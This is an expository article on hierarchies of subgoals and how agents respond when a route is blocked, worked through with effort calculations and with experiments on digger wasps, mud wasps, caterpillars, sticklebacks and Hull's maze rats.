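# Hierarchies of subgoals in animals and artificial planners, and what happens when a route is blocked

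## What a hierarchy of subgoals is

In a hierarchy of subgoals, an agent pursues lower goals because reaching them helps it reach a higher one. To fly to another city, for example, a traveller needs to get a ticket and reach the airport. The traveller can take a train to the airport, or a taxi if the trains have stopped. Psychologists and biologists use the idea to describe how people and animals behave, and artificial intelligence researchers have built it into planning programs. In the common model, a goal has several subgoals. The agent must complete some of them and can choose among others, and if one route is blocked, it tries another.

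Obstacles are especially important in the study of subgoal hierarchies. An object pushed towards a place by some force and an agent heading there for a purpose may move in exactly the same way while the route is open, but they usually move differently once something blocks it.

### Fixed ends and varying means

The American psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Filings near a magnet fly to it and stick, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet while nothing stops him, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and it is an accident whether they reach the magnet. James made the same comparison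 between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A live frog trapped there explores until it finds the way down and out.

James went on to treat the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the criterion of mind, which is more than the contrast requires. His own chapter describes a case that makes this criterion awkward. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the stump moves uselessly, and many frogs then pause and wipe the spot with the left foot. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, since a simple reflex would have kept moving the same leg. James declined to say whether they were right. If every change of means implies deliberation,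 then a spinal cord deliberates. We can avoid this conclusion by defining a goal as a state that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about and that the agent varies its means to reach, because this definition leaves open what happens inside the agent.

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter from his 1945 book, gave five marks of goal-directed behaviour. Action stops once the animal reaches the goal, and usually continues if it does not. The animal may switch to another method or make more use of the methods that still work. The end state is more constant than the starting point or the route. Conditions limit the activity without determining it. Russell allowed exceptions to all five, and he found the same marks in the healing of wounds and the regrowth of limbs, where he assumed no conscious purpose. He also saw that reaching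 an end state is little proof of goal-directedness. An unstable physical system can settle into the same equilibrium from different starts, and a stone rolls to the bottom of a hill, though it does not try another way down when a ledge stops it.

### Steps and alternatives

An agent can reach few goals with a single movement, so it needs subgoals, which are states it pursues because reaching them helps it reach a higher goal. The goal at the top of the hierarchy is called the top goal, and dividing a goal or task into lower ones is called decomposition. A subgoal is a step if the agent must achieve it along with others to reach the goal above (an AND relation), and an alternative if it is one of several that would each be enough (an OR relation).

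Suppose that a dog wants food from a covered dish on the other side of a fence. A small tree for this case contains both relations:

- The dog eats the food (top goal). This takes both of two steps:
  - The dog is on the far side of the fence. Any one of three alternatives will do:
    - it goes through the gate;
    - it squeezes through a gap;
    - it digs under the fence, which again takes two steps, loosening the soil and clearing a hollow wide enough for its body.
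  - The lid is off the dish.

The gate, the gap and the digging are alternatives, so the dog moves on to the next when one fails. Crossing the fence and removing the lid are steps in a sequence, and the dog starts the second only after the first succeeds. People often describe planning as an ordered series of subgoals, each taken up when the one before it is blocked, but that describes only the alternatives. An onlooker who only sees one activity follow another can easily mistake one structure for the other. Opening the gate for the dog would reveal the difference here, because the dog would then leave the gap and the digging alone but still have to deal with the lid.

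Some steps must be done in a fixed order. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* describes a laboratory task in which a subject must respond to every item in a display in the correct sequence, and any error ends the trial. With seven items, blind guessing would succeed once in 5,040 attempts, because there are 5,040 possible orders. Other steps can be done in more than one order. *We do as we construe* points out that people making coffee can add the sugar before or after the milk and get the same drink.

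An agent's fallback order is the order in which it tries alternatives, moving to each one when the one before it fails. Russell took a good example from the zoologist H. S. Jennings's 1906 observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface in a tube it builds. When a stream of carmine particles hits the animal, it at first does nothing, then bends away, several times if necessary. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia and drives the water off. Next it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. If it comes out into the same cloud, it does not go back to bending but contracts again, for longer each time, over ten to fifteen minutes. Finally it tears itself loose and swims off to build a new tube. The order is not quite rigid, because the reversal sometimes comes before the bending. Russell thought that "a practical judgment seems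 to be involved", but the behavior requires only that the cell keep some trace of what has already happened to it.

### The order in which to try alternatives

Some orders of trying the dog's three routes take more effort than others, and we can calculate the difference by assigning numbers to each route. We assume that every attempt takes its full effort whether or not it works, that the dog stops at the first success, and that failing at one route doesn't change the chances of success at the others.

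| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Digging | 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |

A dog that tries the gate first always spends 1 unit of effort on it. It tries the gap only if the gate fails, which happens with probability 0.4, and digs only if both fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its average effort is therefore 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.8 units. In the reverse order, the average is 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 10.25 units. The dog gets across with probability 0.98 in any order, because all three routes fail together with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02.

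Trying the alternatives with the highest chance of success per unit of effort first minimises the average total effort. The proof compares two neighbouring alternatives, A and B, with chances *p* and efforts *c*. Trying A first takes *c*A + (1 − *p*A)*c*B on average, and trying B first takes *c*B + (1 − *p*B)*c*A. The first sum is smaller exactly when *p*A/*c*A is greater than *p*B/*c*B. Swapping the two doesn't affect the attempts before or after them, so any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair whose swap would reduce the average effort.

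Simpler rules of thumb can go wrong. A dog that began with the route most likely to work would dig first, and its average effort would be 10.18. Starting with the route that takes the least effort is right here, but if the gate opened with a chance of only 0.2, its figure in the last column would fall to 0.20 and the dog should try the gap first, although it takes twice as much effort. The assumption that the routes are independent matters more than either of these refinements, because when alternatives share a part that may be blocked, the failure of one makes the other less likely to work.

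### Chances along a sequence of steps

A plan made up of steps succeeds only if every step does. The psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) give an everyday example in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a founding work of cognitive psychology. Somebody brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch. At that moment the plan is little more than the name of an activity. The person fills in the details when the time comes: reading a letter, checking some information, writing the reply, finding a stamp, and dropping the envelope in a mailbox. An agent can therefore hold a goal for hours before breaking it into subgoals.

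If three of these steps, finishing the reply, finding a stamp and reaching the mailbox, each have an independent 0.9 chance of success, the letter goes out with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. More than a quarter of such letters are not sent, even though each step is reliable. If a neighbour can also supply a stamp, with a chance of 0.9, whenever the desk drawer is empty, the middle step fails only when both sources fail, which happens once in a hundred times. The letter then goes out with probability 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.80.

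Giving every step a fallback of this quality raises the figure to 0.97. Keeping a complete second plan of three new steps, which the agent starts if any step of the first plan fails, gives only 0.93. Both arrangements contain six subgoals. The first does better because the agent replaces only the step that failed, while in the second it also discards the steps that worked. This is the argument for local repair, which means changing only the part of a plan that failed. It assumes that the rest of the plan is still good, but a failure sometimes shows that it is not.

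When an agent can choose the order of its steps, the ordering rule also reverses. If no step has a fallback, the agent should first attempt the one with the highest chance of *failure* per unit of effort, because one failed step wastes the work done on all the others.

### From chains of responses to nested tests

None of this explains how an agent gets from one subgoal to the next. An older theory was that responses form a chain, with each producing the sensation that triggers the next. In *The problem of serial order in behavior*, the American psychologist Karl Lashley (1951) argued that this could not be right. One of his arguments was that when people type or play an instrument, their responses often follow each other too quickly for feedback from one to trigger the next. A chain also fails where elements recur. A pianist who has just struck a C cannot tell from that note alone what to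 play next, because different notes follow C in different bars. Lashley proposed that behaviour has a nested structure, with small routines inside larger ones. According to *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, his critique had less influence on the study of animal cognition than on that of human cognition because he took his examples from humans.

Miller and his co-authors shared Lashley's low opinion of chains, but they also criticized their own side. Psychologists such as Edward Tolman held that a rat carries something like a map of its surroundings. The learning theorist Edwin Guthrie objected that such a theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", since nothing in it turns the map into movement. *Images and Plans* concedes the objection and adds a story that Lashley told to Wolfgang Köhler, who had studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, about attending the dedication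 of a bridge in Alaska. Nine miles of road blasted out of cliffs led to a magnificent steel bridge, and on the far side Lashley found an impenetrable forest with a couple of bear trails. He suggested that Köhler's account of insight was in much the same position.

To close the gap, Miller and colleagues proposed replacing the reflex arc as the basic unit of behaviour with the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. They modelled it on feedback devices such as thermostats, which measure the difference between the present state and a set state and act to reduce it. Psych Web's *Negative Feedback*, a chapter for students, goes through Miller and colleagues' example of hammering a nail. The system tests whether the nail sticks up. If it does, the system operates by striking it once with the hammer, then tests again. When the nail no longer sticks up, the system exits and moves on to whatever comes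 next.

The test in this unit is an achievement test, which an agent uses to check whether it has reached a subgoal. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* treats it as a comparator, a mechanism that compares the actual outcome of an action with the expected one and registers a match or a mismatch. An animal's test may detect something other than what an observer would expect. A beetle on its back struggles until it has righted itself, but Russell reported that it also stops, while still upside down, if someone hands it an object to cling to. Its test seems to detect a grip under the feet, which normally comes with being the right way up.

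Units nest because one unit's operation can consist of further units. A hammer blow contains one unit that lifts the hammer until it is high enough and another that brings it down until it strikes. Hammering in the whole nail is in turn one operation within a longer unit, whose test is whether any nail in the plank still sticks up. *Hierarchical processing in the prefrontal cortex in a variety of cognitive domains* defines a hierarchy in these terms, with the higher process controlling the lower and running over a longer time. Nesting may also solve a problem that Lashley's point about speed raises for the TOTE unit. If a typist has no time for feedback between keystrokes, there is no time for a test between them either. The tests can instead come one level up, at the end of a word or a line, with no check on each keystroke. Whether behaviour with this nested form requires a mechanism with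 the same form is a separate question.

The bare unit has a serious gap as a model of what happens at an obstacle, because its only exit is for success. If the nail bends, it still sticks up at each test, so the hammering continues, much as the filings keep pressing on the card. A more flexible unit needs a second exit for failure and a way of deciding that it has failed, such as a limit on the number of blows. The two relations between subgoals can then be described by how the units connect. In a sequence of steps, each unit's success exit leads to the start of the next unit, while in a fallback order the failure exit does.

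### What an agent can do when a route is blocked

A blockage is a change in the world that prevents the agent from reaching its current subgoal by the means it is using. The agent can then persist, try the next alternative, repair the plan locally, replan from a higher level of the hierarchy, or abandon the goal.

Persistence is the simplest response, since a bare TOTE unit already produces it. A pair of sparrows built a nest in the gutter of Russell's house, and each time it was cleared away they built another in the same place. Whether such persistence is a mistake depends on what a failed attempt implies about the next one. If each push at the dog's gate had an independent 0.6 chance of opening it, the dog should keep pushing until it opened, because that would take 1.67 pushes on average and less than half the effort of the best fallback order. If instead the gate is locked on four days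 out of ten and opens at the first push on the rest, the first push still has a 0.6 chance of working, but a second push after a failure has none. An agent that cannot distinguish bad luck from a blockage will sometimes push for too long and sometimes give up too early.

To take the next alternative, an agent needs a stock of alternatives, and *Stentor* appears to have its stock built in. Local repair also requires the agent to carry on with the remaining steps around the changed part. Dung beetles come close to local repair. A beetle normally rolls its ball with its long hind legs. Russell reported that a beetle that has lost both manages with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs too, it also pushes with the end of its abdomen, and it still digs the usual burrow for the ball. Without its fore legs it is helpless, because it has no substitute for their part of the work.

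Replanning means discarding the rest of the plan and making a new one from the present state. The letter-writer who can't find a stamp anywhere may go back to the reason for writing and telephone instead, which removes the stamp, the envelope and the mailbox from the plan. To do this, the agent must have retained the higher goal and be able to produce subgoals that were not in the original plan. Replanning also discards any remaining steps that would still have worked, so it is worthwhile mainly when the failure has spoiled more than one step.

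Abandonment, the last response, can be as well calculated as the others. Digging takes the dog 10 units of effort and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the food, so it makes sense only if the food is worth more than 10/0.9, or about 11 units. If the food is worth 8, the dog does best to try the gate, then the gap, and go home if both fail. This plan takes 1.8 units on average and has a 0.8 chance of success. Whether an action counts as giving up, though, depends on the level of the hierarchy. When *Stentor* tears itself loose, it abandons its tube, but it is also trying its last alternative for getting away from the particles.

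## Wasps and caterpillars whose work is interrupted

An insect that builds a nest and stocks it with food performs many different acts, usually in the same order, to produce something its offspring need. Since the nineteenth century, naturalists have tested whether this behavior is the stepwise plan it looks like by moving an insect's prey, damaging its nest or doing part of its work for it. An insect that checks for the final result should restore what is missing and skip what someone else has already done. If it responds only to the cue for its next act, it may carry on when the work has become useless.

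### Tinbergen's hierarchy of instincts

The best-known hierarchical theory of such behaviour comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who helped found ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions. A leading example in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) was the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring, hormones and longer days activate its reproductive instinct. This instinct, the most general level of the hierarchy, makes the fish migrate to shallow water and look for a territory. The next level down controls fighting, nest building, mating and care of the young. The level below fighting consists of single acts such as biting, chasing and threatening.

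In Tinbergen's theory, each level of the hierarchy has a centre in the nervous system that receives motivation from the centre above. A block stops the motivation from flowing further down until the animal meets a particular stimulus, which it searches for in the meantime. For example, a male stickleback in his territory begins to fight when he sees another male's red belly. His next act depends on the intruder's behaviour, so he chases a fish that flees and bites one that bites him.

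Fighting, building, mating and care of the young are steps, since a male normally has to manage all four to raise offspring. Biting and chasing are alternatives without a fallback order, because the opponent's movements determine which one occurs, and the failure of one does not trigger the other. The theory also gives little role to checking whether a goal has been achieved. Under the theory, an instinct dies down mainly because its last act uses up the motivation, whether or not the act had its normal effect.

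Tinbergen thought that an animal blocked from acting on one instinct could discharge its motivation through the movements of another, even though those movements serve a different goal. He called these seemingly irrelevant acts "displacement activities." Two male sticklebacks that meet at the border of their territories, each inclined both to attack and to flee, often point their heads down and dig in the sand as if starting a nest. Fighting cocks break off to peck at the ground.

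The British ethologist Robert Hinde criticised this picture in 1960. He argued that ethologists had mistaken a metaphor of stored and flowing energy for a mechanism, and that animals often stop an activity because of the stimuli they meet when they reach its end. J. J. A. van Iersel and A. C. Angela Bol, who studied preening in terns, explained displacement without any overflow. They proposed in 1958 that strong tendencies such as incubating and fleeing normally suppress preening, but that when the two are equally strong, they suppress each other and the bird preens. On this account the preening has its ordinary causes, so wet plumage should make a bird in conflict preen more. Later work on terns and other birds supported this prediction, which does not follow from the overflow theory.

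### The digger wasp's inspection visit

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, looked for a hierarchy in an insect. Female digger wasps of the genus *Ammophila* paralyse caterpillars and put them in a burrow as food for a larva. Many digger wasps stock a burrow, close it and never return, but the species Baerends studied keeps bringing food as the larva grows. Each female looks after several burrows at once.

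*Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder (Ammophila campestris Jur.)*, a Dutch report on observations from 1936 and 1937, describes the wasp's routine before anyone had experimented on it. The observers marked wasps with paint and watched a six-by-one-metre strip of heath from 8:00 to 18:00. On 18 July 1937, one female opened a nest at 14:29, scraped it out a little and closed it two minutes later. At 16:08 she returned with a caterpillar. Wasps often visited a nest without prey like this before feeding the larva. When a wasp brought food without such a visit, she had always brought several caterpillars to the same nest the day before. The observers suspected that the wasps made these visits to check whether the larva needed food, but thought it much too early to say so.

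Baerends (1941) published the experiments in *Fortpflanzungsverhalten und Orientierung der Grabwespe Ammophila campestris Jur*. According to *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013), Baerends divided feeding into three phases. In the first, the wasp digs the burrow, brings one caterpillar, lays her egg and closes the burrow. In the second, after a day or more, she visits without prey and then brings one or two caterpillars. In the third, a day later, she again visits without prey, then brings three or more caterpillars and closes the burrow for good.

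Baerends and his future wife gave the wasps plaster nests in which the couple could count and change the caterpillars. They found that the visit without prey was an inspection. The size of the larva and the amount of food the wasp found determined how much she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. In the usual account of these experiments, she brought fewer caterpillars if the experimenters had added some before the inspection, and more if they had removed some. Changes after the inspection made no difference that day, although she entered the chamber with every delivery.

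The wasp therefore checks the larder, but only once, and then aims to deliver the amount she has set. A test-operate-test-exit unit would check again after each caterpillar. The wasp does not, so something other than the larder's contents must end the day's deliveries. Checking once works as long as no caterpillars appear or disappear between trips.

In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied the same species, now called *Ammophila pubescens*, on heaths in Dorset. They offered each of 277 wasps a paralysed caterpillar at the start or end of different phases of nesting. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps ignored the caterpillar or threw it aside, but just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it.

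Oi and colleagues concluded that the wasp accepts prey because of what she learns inside the burrow. But they did not change what was in it, so their counts also fit the simpler explanation that opening and entering a burrow prepares her to feed whatever she finds there. The plaster nests are better evidence. The Dorset trials do show that a wasp can skip a step. All the wasps that were starting to dig refused the caterpillar, but 30 of 33 that had just finished a burrow put it inside and laid an egg on it without hunting first.

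Jeremy Field and Selina Brace found in 2004 that a mother wasp inspecting her burrow does not notice newly deposited larvae of *Metopia*, a parasitic fly. A day later, when the larvae have had time to kill her egg, she recognises that the nest has failed and abandons it.

### The wasp that repeats her inspection

Digger wasps became famous among philosophers for a shorter inspection. A female *Sphex* leaves her paralysed cricket at the mouth of the burrow, goes down alone to inspect the burrow, then comes up and drags the cricket in. When the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was below, she fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. In 1879 he reported repeating this forty times with the same wasp, which never took the cricket straight in.

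H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold the experiment in *The Science of Life* (1931). The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the same story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), which lists *The Science of Life* among its references. He did not name Fabre, and he compared the repetition to a computer subroutine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge from 1973 onwards, and Douglas Hofstadter presented the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett used it to discuss the fear that human beings might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

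Keijzer found that the retellings left out the wasps that broke the loop. Fabre had visited another colony where, after two or three trials, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same sooner or later. He then found a third colony whose wasps did not change their behaviour, and he treated the flexible wasps as exceptions. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a wasp that also changed her behaviour. *The Science of Life* described their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge omitted it.

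Keijzer also gathered later trials, including those of the zoologists Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann:

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty repeats by one wasp; two or three before the first wasp in another colony stopped |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp tested on several days | At most seven repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* (Baerends's species) | Up to twenty repeats, as Baerends had found |
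| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's study is the most systematic. She put each wasp's prey in fifteen different places, between 2 and 8 cm from the entrance, and finally back where the wasp had left it. The wasp always drew it in from there. This suggests that a wasp coming out of her burrow checks whether the prey is in the right place. If it isn't, she usually puts it back and repeats the sequence from the burrow visit onward, although nothing about the burrow has changed since she last looked. She checks for the cue that starts the next act and doesn't use what she learned seconds earlier. The *Ammophila* mother, by contrast, can act on an inspection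 for more than a day.

Brockmann's figures also make Fabre's run of forty repeats less impressive. Excluding the nine wasps that gave up or did not finish, 12 of the other 22 lasted through all fifteen trials. If every trial gave a wasp the same chance of breaking the loop, that chance would be about 4 per cent, because 0.96^15 is about 0.54. At that rate, roughly one such wasp in five would repeat the visit forty times. Forty repeats therefore do not prove that a wasp is unable to stop, though chance alone would hardly explain the differences Fabre found between whole colonies.

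The repeated visit may be useful as well. Brockmann thought wasps reposition prey because it easily gets stuck if they pull it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round underground, so they come up facing the prey. To skip the visit, these wasps first have to learn to turn at the entrance. He also noted that parasites are often near the nests, which would make a second look worthwhile.

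One of Teschner's wasps went beyond leaving out a movement and found a new way to reach the same subgoal. Her burrow was on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars often slide away even when no experimenter moves them. Six times she brought her caterpillar to the opening, turned round, and failed to grab it quickly enough. The seventh time she held it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. Because this was a single success by one wasp, it cannot show how she found the method.

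Baerends explained the mixture of rigidity and flexibility by a hierarchy of internal states, each of which permits only its own actions. Drawing in a caterpillar is a state near the bottom and permits few movements, so a wasp in that state can vary its behavior little. On this view, the cricket experiment tests digger wasps when they are least flexible. Keijzer suggested that the story survived anyway because it suits opposite purposes. Fabre could use it to separate insects from human minds, and Wooldridge could use it to argue that human minds are machines too.

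### Caterpillars moved between hammocks

Moving a wasp's prey sends the wasp back to an earlier step. Moving a builder into another animal's unfinished structure can set its work back or put it ahead. Charles Darwin described such an experiment in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), where he compared instinct with reciting by rote, because people who are interrupted often have to go back to recover the thread. The Swiss naturalist Pierre Huber had studied a caterpillar that makes a complicated hammock in stages. When he moved a caterpillar that had finished, say, six stages into a hammock that had reached only the third, it repeated the fourth, fifth and sixth. When he moved a caterpillar from a hammock at the third stage to one at the sixth, the extra progress seemed to confuse it. It apparently had to start from the third stage, where it had left off, and tried to do work that was already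 finished.

We can compare these results with two simple mechanisms. A caterpillar might follow a fixed internal sequence of steps, or it might respond only to the state of the hammock.

| | Six stages done, hammock at the third | Three stages done, hammock at the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed internal order | Goes on to whatever follows the sixth stage | Repeats finished stages |
| Response to the hammock alone | Repeats the fourth to sixth stages | Goes on to whatever follows the sixth stage |
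| Huber's caterpillars | Repeated the fourth to sixth stages | Tried to repeat finished stages |

Each mechanism correctly predicts only one of the two results. Both results would follow if the caterpillar continued from the stage it had reached or the stage the hammock had reached, whichever was earlier. It would then need some trace of what it had done as well as a response to the hammock in front of it. It does not test for the final result, or it would have accepted the more advanced hammock. Darwin gave the stage numbers only as examples and did not say how many caterpillars Huber had moved, so the evidence supports a general pattern of behaviour but little further detail.

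### A mud funnel broken, buried and pierced

Andrew Smith's experiments on an Australian mud wasp of the genus *Paralastor* are better documented. The wasp digs a nest in the ground and builds a mud funnel over the entrance. Parasitic wasps slip on its smooth inside and fall out. *An investigation of the mechanisms underlying nest construction in the mud wasp* (Smith, 1978) divides the construction of the funnel into five stages. The wasp raises a stem about 3 cm high, then bends it over until the opening is about 20 degrees from horizontal. She spreads the rim into a flange, widens the flange on the side nearest the stem, and extends its edge downwards to form a bell.

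These wasps could repeat or omit stages. Smith broke the nearly complete funnels of twelve wasps back to earlier stages, and all twelve rebuilt them. One wasp did so seven times without slackening. He also took nearly finished funnels from other nests and fixed them over the nests of four wasps that had barely started. Three of the four accepted the funnel and completed it, skipping the earlier stages as Huber's caterpillars could not. The fourth destroyed the funnel and sealed her nest empty, probably because the funnel half blocked her entrance.

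Smith tested what ends the first stage by raising the ground around the stems of four wasps. When they had built about 20 mm of stem, he packed 15 mm of muddy soil around it. They built another 20 mm, and he added another 15 mm of soil. All four ended with funnels within 4 mm of their original height. Each wasp also seemed to have her own standard height. One whose funnel was an exceptional 44 mm rebuilt it to 42 mm and then 43 mm, while the wasp with the shortest funnel in the same test, at 25 mm, rebuilt it to 26 mm and then 23 mm.

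The result was different once the wasps had begun the curve. Smith buried the stems of four more funnels under 15 to 30 mm of soil, and the wasps kept building without adjusting for the higher ground. The bells reached the soil before the wasps could finish them. On another three funnels, he tilted the finished curve until the opening was almost vertical. The wasps extended the curve until the opening was back at about 20 degrees before starting the flange.

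The wasp therefore measures the height of the stem to end the first stage and the angle of the opening to end the second. Each measurement is an achievement test for one subgoal. She does not test whether the whole funnel will fit above the ground, and she no longer corrects the height once she has started the curve. When Smith moulded a false curve low on the shortened stems of five funnels, three wasps treated it as the real one and built unusually low funnels. The other two kept building the stem at the new angle until it was long enough.

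Smith also made holes in funnels. Four wasps replaced pieces missing from the edge of the bell, and four others, whose funnels had reached the flange, filled holes in the neck from the inside. When he made the same hole in the necks of four almost complete funnels, the wasps could reach it for only a few seconds before they lost their grip. They examined the damage and went in and out of the nest. One began building after about ten minutes inside, another within 20 minutes, a third within 7 hours and the last after 20 hours. All four built a second funnel rising from the hole in the first. A fifth wasp, whose funnel was unusually narrow, could brace her legs against its sides, and she filled the hole.

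Smith explained the second funnel by the hole's resemblance, seen from outside, to the hole in the ground from which a wasp starts every funnel. Mud that the wasp puts on the edge of a hole in the neck therefore becomes the start of a new stem. This explanation is simpler than treating the second funnel as a fallback, although the funnel did put a new guard over a gap that the wasp could not close. Smith used the double funnels to argue against the British ethologist William Thorpe, who had suggested that wasps compare the growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one.

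The double funnels alone do not refute an inherited image, because the wasps could not reach the damage. But they could have restored a normal nest by demolishing the pierced funnel and building a new one. *Paralastor* females demolish their funnels when they finish nesting, and one had already destroyed a badly placed funnel in an earlier experiment, yet none of the four wasps with pierced funnels did this. The bells built into the ground are stronger evidence against an inherited image, since those wasps could reach the funnel and still did not correct it.

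In Smith's own model, the wasp inspects the funnel before adding each pellet of mud. She looks for the cue for the next stage. If it is absent, she looks for the cue for the present stage, and if that is absent too, she searches the whole funnel for a cue to where she should resume. This explains how she can return to an earlier stage after damage. His burial experiment fits the model less well. Under the model, a wasp working on the curve of a buried stem should find the stem too short and return to the first stage, unless the curve itself is enough to keep her going. Smith had not seen separate inspections in *Paralastor*, though he had seen them in another mud wasp.

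### Work that directs the worker

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word *stigmergy* in 1959 for the way the results of earlier work guide later work. He was explaining how termites build together. When one termite drops a pellet of soil, the pellet prompts others to drop theirs on the same spot. The heap grows into a pillar, and nearby pillars lean towards each other and form an arch. No termite needs a plan of the arch or an order from another termite. Invernizzi and Ruxton (2021) describe computer models of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, which builds a wall around its queen and brood. Each worker in the models applies the same building rules independently, and together they produce a coherent wall.

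A solitary builder can organise its work in the same way, because each stage it completes provides the stimulus for the next. The mud wasp must still inherit or learn a way of building each stage, a cue that starts it and a standard such as her preferred stem height. She does not need a representation of the whole funnel or a record of her progress. If a storm knocked half of the funnel off, she could tell from the stump where to resume.

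Some of the digger wasp's behaviour follows this pattern too. The Dutch observers saw a female close the open nest of a *Halictus* bee and later that of another wasp, so any open hole seems to be enough to make her start closing it. When she closes her own nest, she picks up lumps of earth and tries them in the tunnel until one fits. She often retries lumps she has already rejected, so although her test of each lump is sound, she apparently doesn't remember which ones have failed.

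Explaining other observations requires something inside the animal as well as cues from the work. The caterpillar in the more advanced hammock resumed from the stage it had reached in its own. The Peckhams' wasp responded differently after finding her prey out of place in several identical trials. The mud wasps with pierced funnels faced the same damage for minutes or hours before they started building, and their hole repairs are not part of the normal building sequence. Smith suggested that particular kinds of damage trigger separate repair behaviour. This still explains the repairs by cues, but it adds a new response for each kind of repair.

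Stigmergy fits the feeding of *Ammophila* larvae least well. After the inspection, the mother acts on what she found, even if the nest's contents have since changed. She also has to choose between nests she cannot see into. Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied these choices on a heath in Surrey. According to the University of Cambridge, the wasps remember the locations of up to nine nests and feed their offspring in order of age. The researchers also replaced some of the first caterpillars with larger ones. The British broadcaster LBC reported that these mothers waited longer before bringing more food to those nests, and used the time to start other offspring.

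Part of this delay may still depend on the state of the nest. Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026) attributes it to a later visit, when the mother apparently judges how much food is left. Such checks are a weaker explanation for the order in which she feeds her young, because she usually keeps to it without opening every nest first. Only 1.5 per cent of the 1,293 deliveries went to another female's nest. According to LBC, mothers made mistakes especially when they had many offspring or when a death had changed the feeding order, as we would expect if they were following a remembered order that no longer matched the nests.

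## Rats with three routes to food

A rat can learn several routes to the same food and take another when one is blocked. It may try them in a fixed order. In the 1930s, American psychologists disagreed about whether a rat simply follows such an order or also knows where its routes join. An experimenter can find out by blocking a stretch that two routes share. A rat that only follows the order will turn from one of these routes to the other, even though the same obstacle blocks both.

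### Routes ranked by habit

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to derive intelligent behaviour from the laws of conditioning. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he used "habit family" to mean a set of learned ways of getting from the same start to the same goal. All the routes in a family end in eating, and a rat begins to make a faint version of its eating response before it reaches the food. Hull assumed that this anticipatory response acts as a stimulus that prompts the first moves of every route. A rat that finds food by one route therefore becomes readier to take the others, even without practising them.

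The family of routes is a hierarchy because some routes are stronger habits than others. Hull held that a reward strengthens the choice of a short route more than that of a long one. For two routes of 27 and 41 units in one maze, he calculated strengths in the ratio 1.81 to 0.77. The rat would eventually settle on the shorter route even if it took the longer one twice as often at first.

To explain how a rat switches routes, Hull proposed that a habit weakens when an obstacle prevents the usual act, much as a dog's conditioned salivation fades when food no longer follows the signal. The habit recovers with rest, and a disturbance such as a buzzer can restore it at once.

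Hull worked through the case of a blind alley that points towards the food. A rat that has learned where the food lies tends to keep running forward, as if it could pass through the closed end. The stimulus just before the barrier prompts the next step forward with a strength of 16 units. Stimuli from further back in the alley also prompt this step, each half as strongly as the one after it, so the total is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or about 32 units. The competing habit of turning round and leaving the alley has a strength of 14 units, so the rat turns when frustration has reduced the forward tendency below 14.

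Hull gave no rate for the decline. If each failed attempt removed a quarter of the remaining forward tendency, it would fall from 32 to 24, then 18, then 13.5, and the rat would turn after its third attempt. The inhibition also spreads back along the alley, weakening with distance from the barrier. If each failure removed only an eighth at the point before the barrier, the tendency there would take seven failures to fall below 14. Once the rat turns at that point, failing to finish the run frustrates it again, and inhibition builds up around the new turning point as well. The rat therefore goes less far into the alley on each trial, until it runs past the entrance.

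Several experimenters had already reported these shrinking visits, so they were not a new prediction. Hull chose the strengths of 32 and 14 only for illustration. Some of his other deductions were riskier. For example, rats should enter alleys that point towards the food more often as they learn where it is, so training should make them perform worse for a while. He listed twenty deductions and acknowledged that many were untested.

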